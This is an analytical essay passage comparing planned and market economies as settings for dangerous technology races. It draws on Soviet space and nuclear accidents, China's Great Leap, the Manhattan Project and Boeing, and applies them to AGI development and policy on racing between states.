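A government commission visited both bureaus that September. Chelomey's deputies showed it wooden models. Korolev's engineers displayed at least ten metal models of their Soyuz spacecraft, with dozens of technicians working around them, and made a much better impression. After more than a year of spending on Chelomey's spaceship, the government then ended work on it, but kept his rocket and told Korolev to design a ship for it. The bureaus had competed to impress officials, as the two imaginary AI institutes did in the earlier example.

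The government's decree, "On Concentrating the Forces of Design Organizations", removed some of the duplication that the bureaus' rivalry had created, but the flight around the Moon and the landing remained separate programmes. According to the NASA history, the main reason was the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution in November 1967. The Communist Party expected every enterprise to mark such occasions with a "gift". Nobody could land on the Moon by then, but a flight around it seemed possible.

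Personal loyalty caused further delay. Korolev's own engineers had designed a guidance system for the new ship, but Nikolai Pilyugin, an old ally, insisted that his institute supply one instead. Pilyugin's system was heavier and used more power, and Korolev's staff warned that it would add two or three years to the project. Korolev chose it anyway, because refusing would have broken an unspoken agreement that had lasted twenty years.

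The programme also lacked an organisation like NASA to coordinate its suppliers, so it was less centrally planned than the American programme in this respect. In early 1967 at least one chief designer didn't know he was supposed to deliver a part that was already behind schedule.

Most of the harm from these rivalries and plan targets was waste and delay rather than danger. A state AI programme with the same divisions might simply reach AGI later than a unified one.

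### The N1

Korolev wanted the N1 to burn kerosene and liquid oxygen. Glushko refused to make the engines because he preferred propellants that are easier to store but highly toxic, and he sided with Chelomey. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines and belonged to a different ministry. Kuznetsov's engines were fairly small, so the N1's first stage needed thirty of them.

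NASA fired the complete first stage of its Moon rocket, the Saturn V, on the ground before it flew. The Soviet programme never built a stand that could do this for its own Moon rocket, the N1, so its engineers had to find many of the faults in flight, and all four launches failed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | A fire broke out in the first stage, and the control system shut down the engines. |
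| 3 July 1969 | An engine failed at lift-off. The rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. |
| 27 June 1971 | The rocket rolled out of control and broke up within a minute. |
| 23 November 1972 | The first stage exploded after 107 seconds, seven seconds before it had finished its work. |

The rockets carried no crew, and the failures killed nobody. By the fourth launch, Americans had landed on the Moon five times, so the race to get there first was over. Kuznetsov had developed better engines, but fitting them would have delayed the launch by at least two and a half years. The commission in charge decided to launch with the old ones, partly to test a new control system. The decision put money and equipment at risk, and was perhaps sensible.

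Rivalry affected the investigation more than the launch. Early data suggested that one of Kuznetsov's engines had failed. Kuznetsov believed that his minister would close his bureau if the engine was to blame, so he argued that the rocket's vibrations had destroyed it. When sensor readings contradicted him, he said the sensors were wrong. A panel set up by his own minister eventually rejected his explanation too. The commission decided that the engine had probably failed, although it noted in its report that others disagreed.

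Kuznetsov feared losing his bureau, so he had a strong reason to deny the fault. But the rocket's designers had an equally strong reason to find it, and the expertise to do so. If one bureau had built both the rocket and the engines, its staff could have agreed on whatever explanation suited them. Rivalry between state bodies can therefore make accidents easier to understand, even when it makes the people involved less honest.

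### The launch-pad disaster of 1960

Haste killed far more people in an earlier project. Korolev's R-7 rocket had launched satellites well but was a poor weapon, and Yangel had designed the R-16 missile to replace it. Days before the R-16's first launch, Khrushchev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union was producing missiles "like sausages". This was untrue of long-range missiles, and the armed forces badly needed the R-16 to work.

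On 23 October 1960, a large propellant leak from the missile on the launch pad delayed the launch by a day. The launch commission, chaired by Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had the missile repaired with its tanks still full. The next day, thirty minutes before the planned launch, about 200 people were still near the pad. When someone suggested that Nedelin leave, he reportedly asked what there was to be afraid of.

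The missile's upper-stage engine then fired by mistake and ignited the propellants below it. The control system had no circuit to stop stray commands from reaching that engine. Siddiqi puts the death toll at 126, but other counts range from 92 to 165. Nedelin was among the dead. Yangel survived because he had gone into a bunker to smoke.

Yangel had a personal reason to hurry, since a successful R-16 would put him ahead of Korolev, but Nedelin had much less reason to care which bureau won. He wanted a working missile to aim at the United States, and a general in a market economy might have wanted one just as badly. So the disaster is weak evidence that rivalry between bureaus was dangerous.

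The Nedelin case is better evidence of the need for independent safety checks. Nedelin commanded the forces that would use the missile and also led the commission that decided whether to continue with the launch, so nobody at the site could easily overrule him. An AI programme would have the same weakness if the general who wanted a new system also decided whether it was safe to switch on.

The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and kept to this story until 1989. Survivors could not discuss the disaster openly until 1990. A private company in a country with a free press could hardly have hidden more than a hundred deaths.

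Soviet engineers could be careful in the same period. In September 1960 Korolev and the other chief designers emphasised the pilot's safety in a long document describing the backup systems for Vostok, the first spacecraft meant to carry a person. Korolev stressed to designers, factory directors and military managers that a cosmonaut's life depended on their work. Soviet leaders wanted the first crewed flight that December, before the Americans could launch a person, but Korolev's bureau missed that date. It completed two successful test flights with dogs in March 1961, and Yuri Gagarin flew the following month.

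The foreign rival and the political system were the same in both cases, but the leaders wanted the Vostok cosmonaut to come back alive as a hero. Pressure from abroad therefore doesn't always make a state programme reckless, and much depends on whether its leaders would see an accident as a defeat.

### Soyuz 1

Korolev died in January 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin took over the bureau. The first crewed flight of its next spacecraft, Soyuz, was to be part of an ambitious mission in which two Soyuz craft would dock in orbit and two cosmonauts would cross from one to the other in spacesuits.

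When engineers began testing the first flight model in May 1966, they found 2,123 defects, and the job took four months instead of the thirty days they had expected. The parachute system failed in two of seven drop tests. Meanwhile, according to the NASA history, a deputy minister held a meeting at the assembly shop every morning and signed lists of bonuses for speeding up the work.

Three attempts to fly the spacecraft without a crew all went wrong. In November 1966 one lost most of its manoeuvring fuel within fifteen minutes, and its self-destruct system blew it up as it came down off course. In December a fire on the launch pad led to an explosion that killed an officer. In February 1967 a third craft returned with a hole in its base that would have killed anyone on board.

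Mishin's engineers strengthened the heat shield and debated whether to fly another test without a crew. One department head objected that the new shield had not been tested enough, but most of the engineers and designers recommended sending cosmonauts.

Vladimir Komarov took off alone in Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967. One of the two solar panels failed to open, and the craft could not orient itself properly, so the commission in charge cancelled the launch of Soyuz 2. Komarov lined the ship up for re-entry by hand, using a procedure no cosmonaut had practised. Then the main parachute stuck in its container and the reserve parachute failed to inflate. The capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour, killing him.

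The official inquiry blamed the design of the parachute container, but according to the NASA history, another explanation is more likely. Before the flight, technicians heated the spacecraft in a chamber to harden a protective resin, but they left the covers off the parachute containers. The resin would have formed a rough coating inside the containers that kept the parachute from sliding out. Workers who knew about the mistake kept quiet to avoid incriminating themselves. The government later dismissed the parachute's designer, whom this explanation would have cleared.

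The technicians had treated Soyuz 2 the same way. If the solar panel had opened and the mission had gone ahead, all four cosmonauts would probably have died.

Rivalry between bureaus explains little of this. Chelomey had no competing spacecraft ready for the same mission. Mishin's bureau spent months fighting the Air Force over who would choose and train the crew, but that dispute mainly wasted time.

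Political dates probably mattered more, since officials seem to have timed the flight for around the May Day holiday. The contest with the United States mattered most. The Soviet Union had not sent anyone into space for two years, while the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions. No order from the leadership to launch regardless has come to light, but when the leaders complained about the lack of successes, chief designers had reason to fear for their jobs.

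Mishin later said that he had always been under pressure from above, but he denied that deadlines had caused the accident. He believed that anyone responsible for one of the spacecraft's systems would not have approved the flight if they had doubted that system. That may be true, but people under pressure can also persuade themselves that a system is ready, although three failed tests should have made that harder.

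OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results, while the Soyuz managers, who had no domestic competitor, launched despite worse ones. That comparison is awkward for defenders of planning, though one example on each side proves little. The Soyuz launch does show that removing competition between firms doesn't guarantee that managers will act on a bad test.

### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine had no competitor at home or abroad. Its fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. If the plant lost outside power, diesel generators would take about a minute to start running the cooling pumps. Engineers wanted to show that the turbine could power the pumps until then as it slowed down.

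The plant had put the reactor into service in December 1983 without completing this test. Many accounts blame the annual plan, because a reactor finished by the end of December counted towards that year's target and its builders could collect their bonuses. This is plausible and resembles the rush before deadlines that Berliner found in Soviet factories, but it only explains why the test was still unfinished in 1986, not why the reactor exploded.

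Demand for output also delayed the test. On the afternoon of 25 April, with the reactor already at half power, the controller of the Kyiv electricity grid asked the plant to keep generating. The operators agreed and waited about nine hours, so a night shift that had not prepared for the test had to carry it out.

The most authoritative international account of the Chernobyl accident is INSAG-7, a 1992 report by an expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1986 the same group had relied on information from Soviet officials and put most of the blame on the operators. INSAG-7 still criticised the operators but gave much more weight to the reactor's design. The reactor could become unstable at low power because its power tended to rise as its cooling water turned to steam. Its control rods also had a serious flaw. Operators inserted them to shut the reactor down, but if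 the rods had been almost fully withdrawn, inserting them could briefly increase the power first.

Soviet specialists had seen this effect in tests at another plant in 1983. The designers told other organisations and promised changes but had not made them by 1986, and the operators' instructions did not explain the danger. An accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad in 1975 had also given some warning. INSAG-7 described a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry and found that the regulators lacked the independence and power to correct it.

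The Soviet system produced the Chernobyl catastrophe through failures that did not come from racing. A planned AI programme could fail in the same way if its designers knew of a fault but its operators did not, and its inspectors were too weak to force a repair. Together with Hausman's study of American reactors, Chernobyl suggests that a strong regulator matters more than the absence of competition, at least for nuclear power.

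### The harvest contest

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China and increase its harvests quickly. Newspapers called record harvests "satellites", after the Soviet Sputnik, and local officials competed to announce bigger ones. In September 1958 one county in Guangxi claimed a rice yield of about 65 tonnes per mu (a fifteenth of a hectare), when a good crop would have been a few hundred kilograms. Officials had packed the plot with rice plants from other fields. The government first announced a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the true figure was probably about 200 million.

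These claims were deadly because the state used them to decide how much grain to take. Suppose, for illustration, that a county harvests 100 tonnes and its people need 60 to survive. If the state takes 30 percent, 70 tonnes remain. But if the county's leaders report a harvest of 200 tonnes, the state takes 60, which leaves 40. An honest official in the next county would look like a failure by comparison. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

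In a statistical study, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) argued that ambition made some provincial leaders take more grain than others. They compared alternate members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with the full members ranked above them. According to a summary of the reasoning quoted in Farley's *Displays of Loyalty* (2011), alternate members could still win promotion, but full members had little hope of rising further. The next step for full members was the Politburo, which had about twenty members. Most of these had taken part in the party's early struggles, and it was very hard for anyone else to join them.

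Kung and Chen estimated that the share of grain taken in excess was about 3 percent higher in provinces run by alternate members. They linked this difference to about 1.11 additional deaths per thousand people, or about 44,000 deaths in a province of 40 million. They calculated that political rank alone could explain 16.83 percent of the excess death rate, so most of it must have had other causes.

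These estimates may be wrong. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023), a notice from the editors of the American Political Science Review, warns that the study, published in the same journal, may contain errors, including miscalculated indicators, that make its core findings unreliable. Nobody can easily check this because, according to the researchers, the original data are no longer available.

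*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014), a follow-up by one of the two researchers, found an even stronger effect. It compared leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. The difference in the grain they took was three times the average difference between full and alternate members. Kung suggests this may explain why Mao promoted a few radical, lower-ranking full members shortly before the campaign, as an example to others who had stopped trying. If so, Mao deliberately made the contest fiercer. Because Kung worked on both studies, the second does not independently confirm the first.

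Fear may have driven local officials as much as ambition did. The party had purged many of them in its Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, and those who survived had good reason to prove their loyalty by delivering more than the state asked for. Some of the excess would also have occurred without competition between officials, because the government based quotas on earlier harvests and so took too much grain when output fell, even from places that had reported their harvests accurately.

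Whatever the size of the effect, historians have thoroughly documented the false claims, which are the best example in this section of a dangerous contest between officials in a planned economy. Mao wanted to overtake Britain in steel production, but no foreign government was forcing Chinese counties to exaggerate their rice yields, and private profit played no part.

Officials in the harvest contest competed mainly through what they reported, whereas developers in an AI race compete to build something quickly. But managers of rival AI institutes could also exaggerate, for example by overstating how safe their systems are. The Chinese government was badly misled about harvests even though grain is easy to weigh, and there is no equally simple way to measure whether an advanced AI system is safe.

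### When leaders stopped a contest

Soviet leaders sometimes used their power to end duplication. In the mid-1960s, Chelomey and Dmitri Kozlov, who ran a branch of Korolev's bureau, each proposed a military space station, partly in response to the US Air Force's project. A council at the defence ministry compared the two designs in early 1966 and recommended Chelomey's. Kozlov's team then had to give Chelomey all its technical documents. Two companies would be unlikely to share their work like this unless one had bought the other.

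The leadership ended the Moon programmes too, though only after long delays. In August 1971 a commission recommended that Mishin's bureau stop work on its existing lunar ships and design more capable ones. In 1974 the leadership dismissed Mishin, merged his bureau with Glushko's and put Glushko in charge. Glushko stopped work on the N1, a rocket he had opposed from the beginning, even though two more were almost ready to fly. The merger ended the rivalry by giving one competitor control of the other's project, but it is hard to know whether Glushko would have stopped the N1 if he had judged it purely on its merits.

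Soviet managers also put off a dangerous flight when delay meant losing to the United States. In November 1968 an uncrewed test craft lost cabin pressure on its way back from the Moon and then crashed. A crew might have died, so the managers did not send cosmonauts on the next flight. A month later, three Americans orbited the Moon in Apollo 8. The Soviet programme to fly around the Moon ended in 1970 without carrying a person. This is the best evidence here that a planned system can choose caution during a race, although Komarov's death in 1967 had made the danger hard to ignore.

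Outside the space programme, the Soviet leadership in August 1986 dropped an enormous plan to divert northern and Siberian rivers south. Scientists and writers had warned of environmental damage for years. They succeeded when the government was beginning to allow more public criticism, so the case also supports the argument that planners need independent critics.

China's leaders eventually reversed the Great Leap as well. By 1961 they were taking less grain from the countryside, importing food and letting peasants farm small private plots again. The concentration of power that let Mao launch the campaign nationwide also let the leadership reverse it nationwide. But by then the famine had lasted about two years, and in 1959 Mao had removed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the campaign.

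### Accidents in market economies

Three months before Komarov died, three American astronauts were killed in a launch pad rehearsal when an electrical fault started a fire in their Apollo 1 capsule, which was full of pure oxygen. The Americans also had a political deadline, because President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing before the end of the decade. In March 1967, the month before Komarov's flight, the general who oversaw the Soviet cosmonauts implied in a radio interview that needless haste had killed the Americans and that the Soviet programme was free of it.

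Both countries then stopped flying crews, the United States for about 20 months and the Soviet Union for about 18, so the two systems were similarly cautious after fatal accidents. They differed more in what they disclosed. NASA published its findings, and Congress questioned NASA's managers in public. The Soviet government kept the details of the Soyuz 1 investigation secret for decades.

Japan's Fukushima disaster in 2011 is a closer match for Chernobyl, and it shows that inspectors can be as weak in a market economy as in a planned one. The plant belonged to TEPCO, a private company with little competition in its region. A tsunami caused the meltdowns, but a commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. TEPCO had known that a large tsunami was possible and had not prepared for it.

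Boeing's 737 MAX is the best case for the argument against competing firms. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a new, more efficient plane from its European rival, Airbus, so it decided to update an old model instead of taking longer to design a new one. The update included software that could push the plane's nose down if a single sensor gave a false reading, and Boeing didn't tell most pilots about it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives found that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule.

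A single state-owned aircraft maker, protected from imports, would not have faced that competitive pressure, though the plan might have set it a delivery date. Boeing also had unusually weak supervision, because the American regulator let the company's own employees do much of the safety approval. After the second crash, China's regulator was the first to ground the plane, and the American one was among the last.

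## How fast planned economies innovate, and what foreign rivalry does to them

Soviet leaders followed rockets and missiles closely, but most Soviet factories made ordinary goods such as shoes and tractors, and were slow to change their products or methods. Some people count this slowness in favour of planning. If AGI is dangerous, an economy that takes decades longer to build it would give the world decades more of safety. That could be true even if every official were reckless, as long as none of them made much progress towards AGI.

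### Kornai's list

In *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010), Kornai compared capitalism and socialism by listing revolutionary products, such as the computer and the mobile phone, and recording where each first came into wide use. He concluded that capitalism had produced every revolutionary product for civilians, and that socialism had developed at most new military ones.

Kornai counted innovations, which are inventions that have reached large numbers of people. Socialist countries had plenty of inventors. In the 1970s, for example, the Hungarian engineer Marcell Jánosi designed a small floppy disk in a hard plastic case, years before similar disks became common in the West. The state factory that employed him never made many, the patent lapsed, and foreign companies took the market.

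Kornai chose the items on the list himself, and a list of consumer products favours economies in which firms compete for consumers. Most socialist countries were also poorer than the United States, and poor market economies didn't produce many revolutionary products either. Czechoslovakia is a better test because it was already highly developed when the communists took power. Pelikan's *Evolution of Structures, Schumpeter Efficiency, and a Limit to Socialist Economic Reforms* (1990) uses it as a striking example of a country that failed to build new high-technology industries under socialism.

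Synthetic rubber is perhaps the best candidate for an exception. The Soviet Union began making it on a large scale in 1932, ahead of most other countries. But it did so partly because an enemy could have cut off its imports of natural rubber, so foreign rivalry contributed even in this case.

Planned economies were also slow to spread technology they already had. Soviet engineers were among the first to cast steel continuously, which wastes less metal than pouring it into separate moulds. By the late 1980s, Japan cast over 90 percent of its steel this way, while the Soviet Union cast less than 20 percent.

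### Why managers avoided new technology

Berliner's *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976) explains why Soviet factory managers had little to gain from new methods. As a made-up example, suppose a factory has to make 1,000 tractors a year, and a new assembly line would raise its output by 20 percent. Installing the line stops work for two months, so the factory makes only 833 tractors that year and the manager loses his bonus. The next year it makes 1,200, but under the ratchet his target has also risen to 1,200, so he has given up a bonus for a harder job. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader from 1964 to 1982, complained that managers avoided innovation as the devil avoids incense.

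Inventors in a planned economy also had few people to ask for money. If ten investors decide independently and each has a 20 percent chance of backing a project, the chance that at least one will back it is 89 percent. If a single, equally sceptical ministry decides, the chance is 20 percent. This is an advantage of planning when the project is dangerous, because one optimistic investor is enough to start it in a market economy. However, the ministry would turn down useful projects just as often.

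These obstacles apply more to using AI than to building it. A tractor factory would have good reason to avoid an AI system that disrupted its work, and with fewer customers, AI developers would have less money to spend on the next system. But a laboratory whose plan target is a new AI system can't meet that target by avoiding innovation. If leaders cared enough about AI to set up such a laboratory and give it a deadline, factory managers' reluctance to adopt AI would not slow its development much.

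### The Soviet internet

In 1962 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network, known by its Russian initials OGAS, to help run the Soviet economy. A centre in Moscow would connect over existing telephone lines to as many as 200 centres in other cities and 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Glushkov estimated that without such a change, the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980.

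The armed forces had used networked computers for missile defence since the 1950s, so the technology was within reach. But they didn't want to share, and in 1959 they had blocked an earlier proposal for a national network because it would have meant giving information to civilian planners.

The Politburo, the party's highest committee, considered OGAS on 1 October 1970, with Brezhnev and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, absent. The Central Statistical Administration was to run the network, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw this as a threat to his own ministry. He suggested starting with something simpler and praised computers that controlled hen-house lights to increase egg production. The Politburo didn't approve the full network or quite reject it, and the next year's party congress endorsed only local computer systems. According to Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*,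 a group of economists who had also been working on a network gave up and turned to less controversial projects, such as modelling individual enterprises.

In *How Not to Network a Nation*, an e-flux extract from his standard history of OGAS, the failed Soviet project to build a national computer network, Benjamin Peters contrasts OGAS with ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet. ARPANET was well funded by the American state and its researchers worked together, while Soviet institutions fought each other for their own advantage. He concludes that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". In Gershon's interview with him, *Questions for Ben Peters*, he rejects the usual explanations that censorship, backward technology or an inefficient hierarchy caused the failure. He thinks the Soviet state was less centralised than people suppose,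 and that its ministries were free to resist reforms that didn't suit them.

Peters is persuasive about the infighting, but the comparison with ARPANET is a little unfair to the Soviet side. ARPANET began in 1969 with four research sites and didn't require any government department to give up power, whereas OGAS would have let the centre monitor every ministry. The Pentagon also paid for ARPANET, so the American project benefited from the Cold War in a way that OGAS, a civilian planning network, did not.

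The rivalry over OGAS delayed the network because Garbuzov wanted to stop the statisticians from building one, not to build a better one first. Officials might obstruct an AGI in the same way if it could do their ministry's work, and this is probably the best reason to expect a planned economy to reach AGI late. They would be less likely to obstruct a system that made their own ministry stronger.

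A country can innovate slowly and still alarm its rivals. The Americans didn't know that OGAS would fail, and in 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that an "all out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviet Union a tremendous advantage.

### Did the Soviet Union spend the most on research?

One reply to Kornai is that in 1980 the Soviet Union led the world in research spending as a share of GDP. According to Soviet statistics, it spent about 22 billion roubles on science that year, nearly 5 percent of national income, but the Soviet definition of national income left out most services. The spending was roughly 3.5 percent of the whole economy by Western estimates of its size. The United States spent about 2.3 percent, and West Germany and Japan spent similar shares.

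The claim is therefore probably true, at least among large economies. The exact figure is uncertain because Soviet officials set prices and hid much of the military budget. The American economy was about twice the size of the Soviet one, so the United States still spent more in total.

By most estimates, at least half of Soviet research spending went to military research, which Kornai had excluded from his list, so the claim doesn't show that he was wrong. It does show that a planned economy can put enormous resources into research if its leaders want to. Pelikan adds that the Soviet system's successes in space and weapons hid its failures in civilian technology from many Western observers.

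### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date. After the Americans bombed Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, in charge and gave him almost anything he asked for, including prison labour. Spies supplied the American design, and Soviet scientists copied it because copying was the surest way to succeed quickly.

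The plutonium came from a secret plant at Mayak, in the Urals. In early 1949, tubes in its reactor corroded and began to leak. The country had too little uranium to replace the fuel, so workers took out the radioactive pieces, sorted them and put back those they could still use. Many received dangerous doses of radiation. That year, the plant also began pouring radioactive waste into the Techa river. Nearly 30,000 people lived along its banks, and many drank the water.

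The plant also kept its most radioactive waste in underground tanks. The cooling system of one tank failed, and on 29 September 1957 the dried waste exploded with the force of at least 70 tonnes of TNT. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym because the plant's own town did not appear on maps. The blast apparently killed nobody immediately, but it contaminated at least 15,000 square kilometres. The government moved about 10,000 people out over the next two years, many of them only after months of exposure. Estimates of later cancer deaths vary widely, partly because many victims had also drunk from the river.

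A local newspaper told readers that the strange glow in the sky was the northern lights. Most people outside the region knew nothing about the explosion until 1976, when the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in a British magazine. The Soviet government admitted it in 1989. The CIA had known about an accident for years but had not disclosed it either.

Foreign rivalry helps explain the early harm at Mayak. In 1949 only the United States had the bomb, so waiting a year for new fuel seemed intolerable. Rivalry explains the 1957 explosion less directly, because by then the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb and had time to repair a cooling system. The danger now came largely from neglect at a plant that the state had built in a hurry and kept secret.

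Britain had a similar accident less than two weeks later, on 10 October 1957, when a reactor at Windscale that made material for nuclear weapons caught fire. Britain wanted a hydrogen bomb before a test ban could stop it, and its engineers had changed the reactor's fuel to produce more of what the bomb needed. The fire caused around 100 deaths from cancer, according to later estimates. The public knew about the fire because the government destroyed milk from the surrounding farms, but the government withheld the full report for thirty years. Britain had a market economy, though the reactor belonged to a state body. With a foreign rival and a military secret to protect, Britain took some of the same risks but concealed less.

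### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme to make them. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, but many people in the Soviet programme believed they were still racing a secret American programme.

On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died, most of whom lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind. The best-known explanation comes from Ken Alibek, who later became a senior manager in the programme and then moved to the United States. He said a worker removed a clogged air filter and left a note, but his supervisor didn't copy it into the logbook. The next shift saw no mention of the filter there and started the machines. Alibek heard this second-hand, so the details may be wrong.

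Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists hid tissue samples and notes, which later helped prove that the victims had inhaled the spores. The Soviet government kept blaming meat until the country collapsed. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the local party leader in 1979, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

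If Alibek is right, the immediate cause of the anthrax leak was a missing logbook entry, which could happen in any laboratory. But fear of a foreign rival gave the government a reason to make tonnes of anthrax in a city of over a million people, and secrecy then stopped doctors from learning what they were treating. An AI laboratory working in secret for the same reason could also delay a warning, and a dangerous AI system might spread faster than anthrax, which doesn't normally pass from person to person.

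### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb programme had no domestic competitor. From 1942 the US Army controlled the money, the uranium and the laboratories. Private companies did much of the work, but they weren't competing to sell a bomb. DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium reactors, accepted a profit of one dollar. Yet the project went from a plan to a working bomb in about three years, because the scientists feared that Germany would build one first.

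The Manhattan Project kept hurrying even after American investigators in Europe had found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left as a result. Almost everyone else stayed, by then with the war against Japan in mind. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, later said they had been under incredible pressure to test the bomb before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945. They tested it the day before the conference opened, after a night of thunderstorms, without warning the people who lived downwind.

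The project's scientists had also considered a much larger danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on races between states, recounts that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but some worry remained until the test. The scientists deserve credit for checking, but a few people decided in secret that the remaining risk was acceptable, and nobody outside the project could question them.

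In one case, caution also sped up the project. Physicists calculated that each reactor needed about 1,500 fuel channels, and DuPont's engineers insisted on roughly 500 more in case something went wrong. Some physicists thought this was a waste of time. When the first reactor started up, an unexpected by-product of the reaction shut it down, and only the extra channels gave it enough power to keep running. Without them, DuPont might have had to rebuild the reactor.

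The Manhattan Project shows that a foreign rival, even an imaginary one, is enough to make a country hurry without competition between its firms. Domestic competition could still add to the danger, since several competing bomb companies might have taken even more risks.

### Would planners treat AI like shoes or like missiles?

A planned economy would probably develop AI slowly if its leaders saw it as a way to improve shops and offices, and much faster if they saw it as a weapon. Soviet leaders saw OGAS in the first way, although it used the same kind of technology as the missile-defence network. The speed of development depended less on what a machine could do than on whether the leaders thought a foreign enemy might use it against them.

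Leaders in 2026 have plenty of reasons to think AI could decide the rivalry between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some writers expect the first country to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI, to be able to take over the world. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A planning authority that believed this would be unlikely to give AI as low a priority as consumer goods such as shoes.

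Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Each government may therefore misjudge the other's progress. The Americans who feared OGAS and the physicists who feared a German bomb both overestimated their rivals.

But a state that badly wanted AI might still be slow to build it. The Soviet bomb programme needed a few kilograms of plutonium, which the state could make at one secret site. The advanced chips behind frontier AI come from an industry that grew up selling computers and phones to ordinary customers. The Soviet Union was bad at this kind of industry. By the early 1970s its ministries had produced so many incompatible computers that the government decided to copy American models. A planned economy that treated AI as a strategic priority might therefore still fall behind because of its weak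 civilian industry, and be desperate to catch up.

### Why a late arrival may not be a safe one

If only one country adopts central planning, the resulting slowdown can delay AGI only until another country builds it. Suppose the United States is a year ahead of everyone else and slows down by ten years. AGI would arrive perhaps one year later, in a different country. Delaying AGI by the full ten years would require every other country that could build it to slow down too.

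The slow country might also become more reckless. Stafford and colleagues model two states that gain technical knowledge over time. In each period, a state can wait or use the technology. Choosing a more powerful version improves its chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. A state that is far behind usually waits, because cutting corners would hardly improve its chances. If the two states are only moderately hostile, the one behind waits even when it is fairly close. But if they are very hostile and the gap is small, the one behind takes the risk, and the leader may then take more risks too. In that case, the shared danger would fall if the slower state caught up.

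The Soviet Union in 1949 was close to this last case. Stafford and colleagues give the milder example that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to neglect safety to catch up, but Russia might. So being slow is fairly safe for a country with friendly rivals, or one so far behind that it has given up. It is most dangerous for a capable country that is losing to an enemy.

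Even without a foreign rival, the benefit of delay depends, as in Gan's model, on how much safety knowledge grows in the meantime. To use invented figures, suppose that making AGI safe takes 100 units of safety knowledge. A market economy gains 10 units a year and reaches AGI in five years, so it has 50. A planned economy that does everything at half the speed gains 5 units a year and reaches AGI in ten years, so it also has 50 and is no safer. It would reach 100 only if its safety research kept up the faster pace while the rest of its AI work slowed down. The habits that made Soviet industry slow would probably affect both kinds of research, since managers who won't risk their bonuses on a better assembly line are unlikely to risk them on a new way of testing AI for deception.

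A slow country can also copy from a faster one, as the Soviet Union copied the American bomb. A design is easier to steal than the experience of the people who made it. Spies who stole a finished AI model from a foreign developer might not learn which tests it had failed during development.

Safety research can temporarily increase the total risk, an effect that Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. In their model, a modest improvement in safety can lead a state to use a powerful version of the technology that it would previously have thought too dangerous. Further improvements eventually bring the risk down. This effect could occur in a planned economy as easily as in a market one.

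Rendall and colleagues think states can avoid an all-out race. In their view, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and an American race could provoke the competition that Americans fear. They recommend that the United States improve AI safety both alone and with other countries. They see three dangers in a race: the rival may win, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of AI. Slow development at home would not by itself reduce the first two dangers, and it might make the rival more likely to win.

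## China's AI industry: state direction and competing firms

Both sides of the debate cite China, the only country besides the United States with several companies near the frontier of AI. People who distrust markets note that the Chinese government reviews AI models before the public can use them, and that it can stop a company quickly. In November 2020, for example, regulators halted a record share sale by Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. Critics of planning reply that the government also promotes AI to increase national power, and that Chinese companies compete at least as fiercely as American ones.

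Socialists and libertarians can also each deny that China's AI industry represents the system they favor. If a Chinese developer behaves recklessly, socialists can blame its shareholders, while libertarians can blame the Communist Party.

China hasn't had a Soviet-style planned economy for decades. In the 1980s it let factories sell whatever they produced beyond their plan quotas at market prices, and by the late 1990s the market set most prices. The state still owns the biggest banks and telephone companies and publishes five-year plans, but these mostly set goals for the country rather than production targets for each enterprise. Two AI start-ups, MiniMax and Z.ai, have sold shares in Hong Kong, choose their own products and prices, and can go bankrupt. Studying China can therefore show how firms compete under heavy state direction, but not how Soviet-style planners would have handled AI.

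### What the state decides

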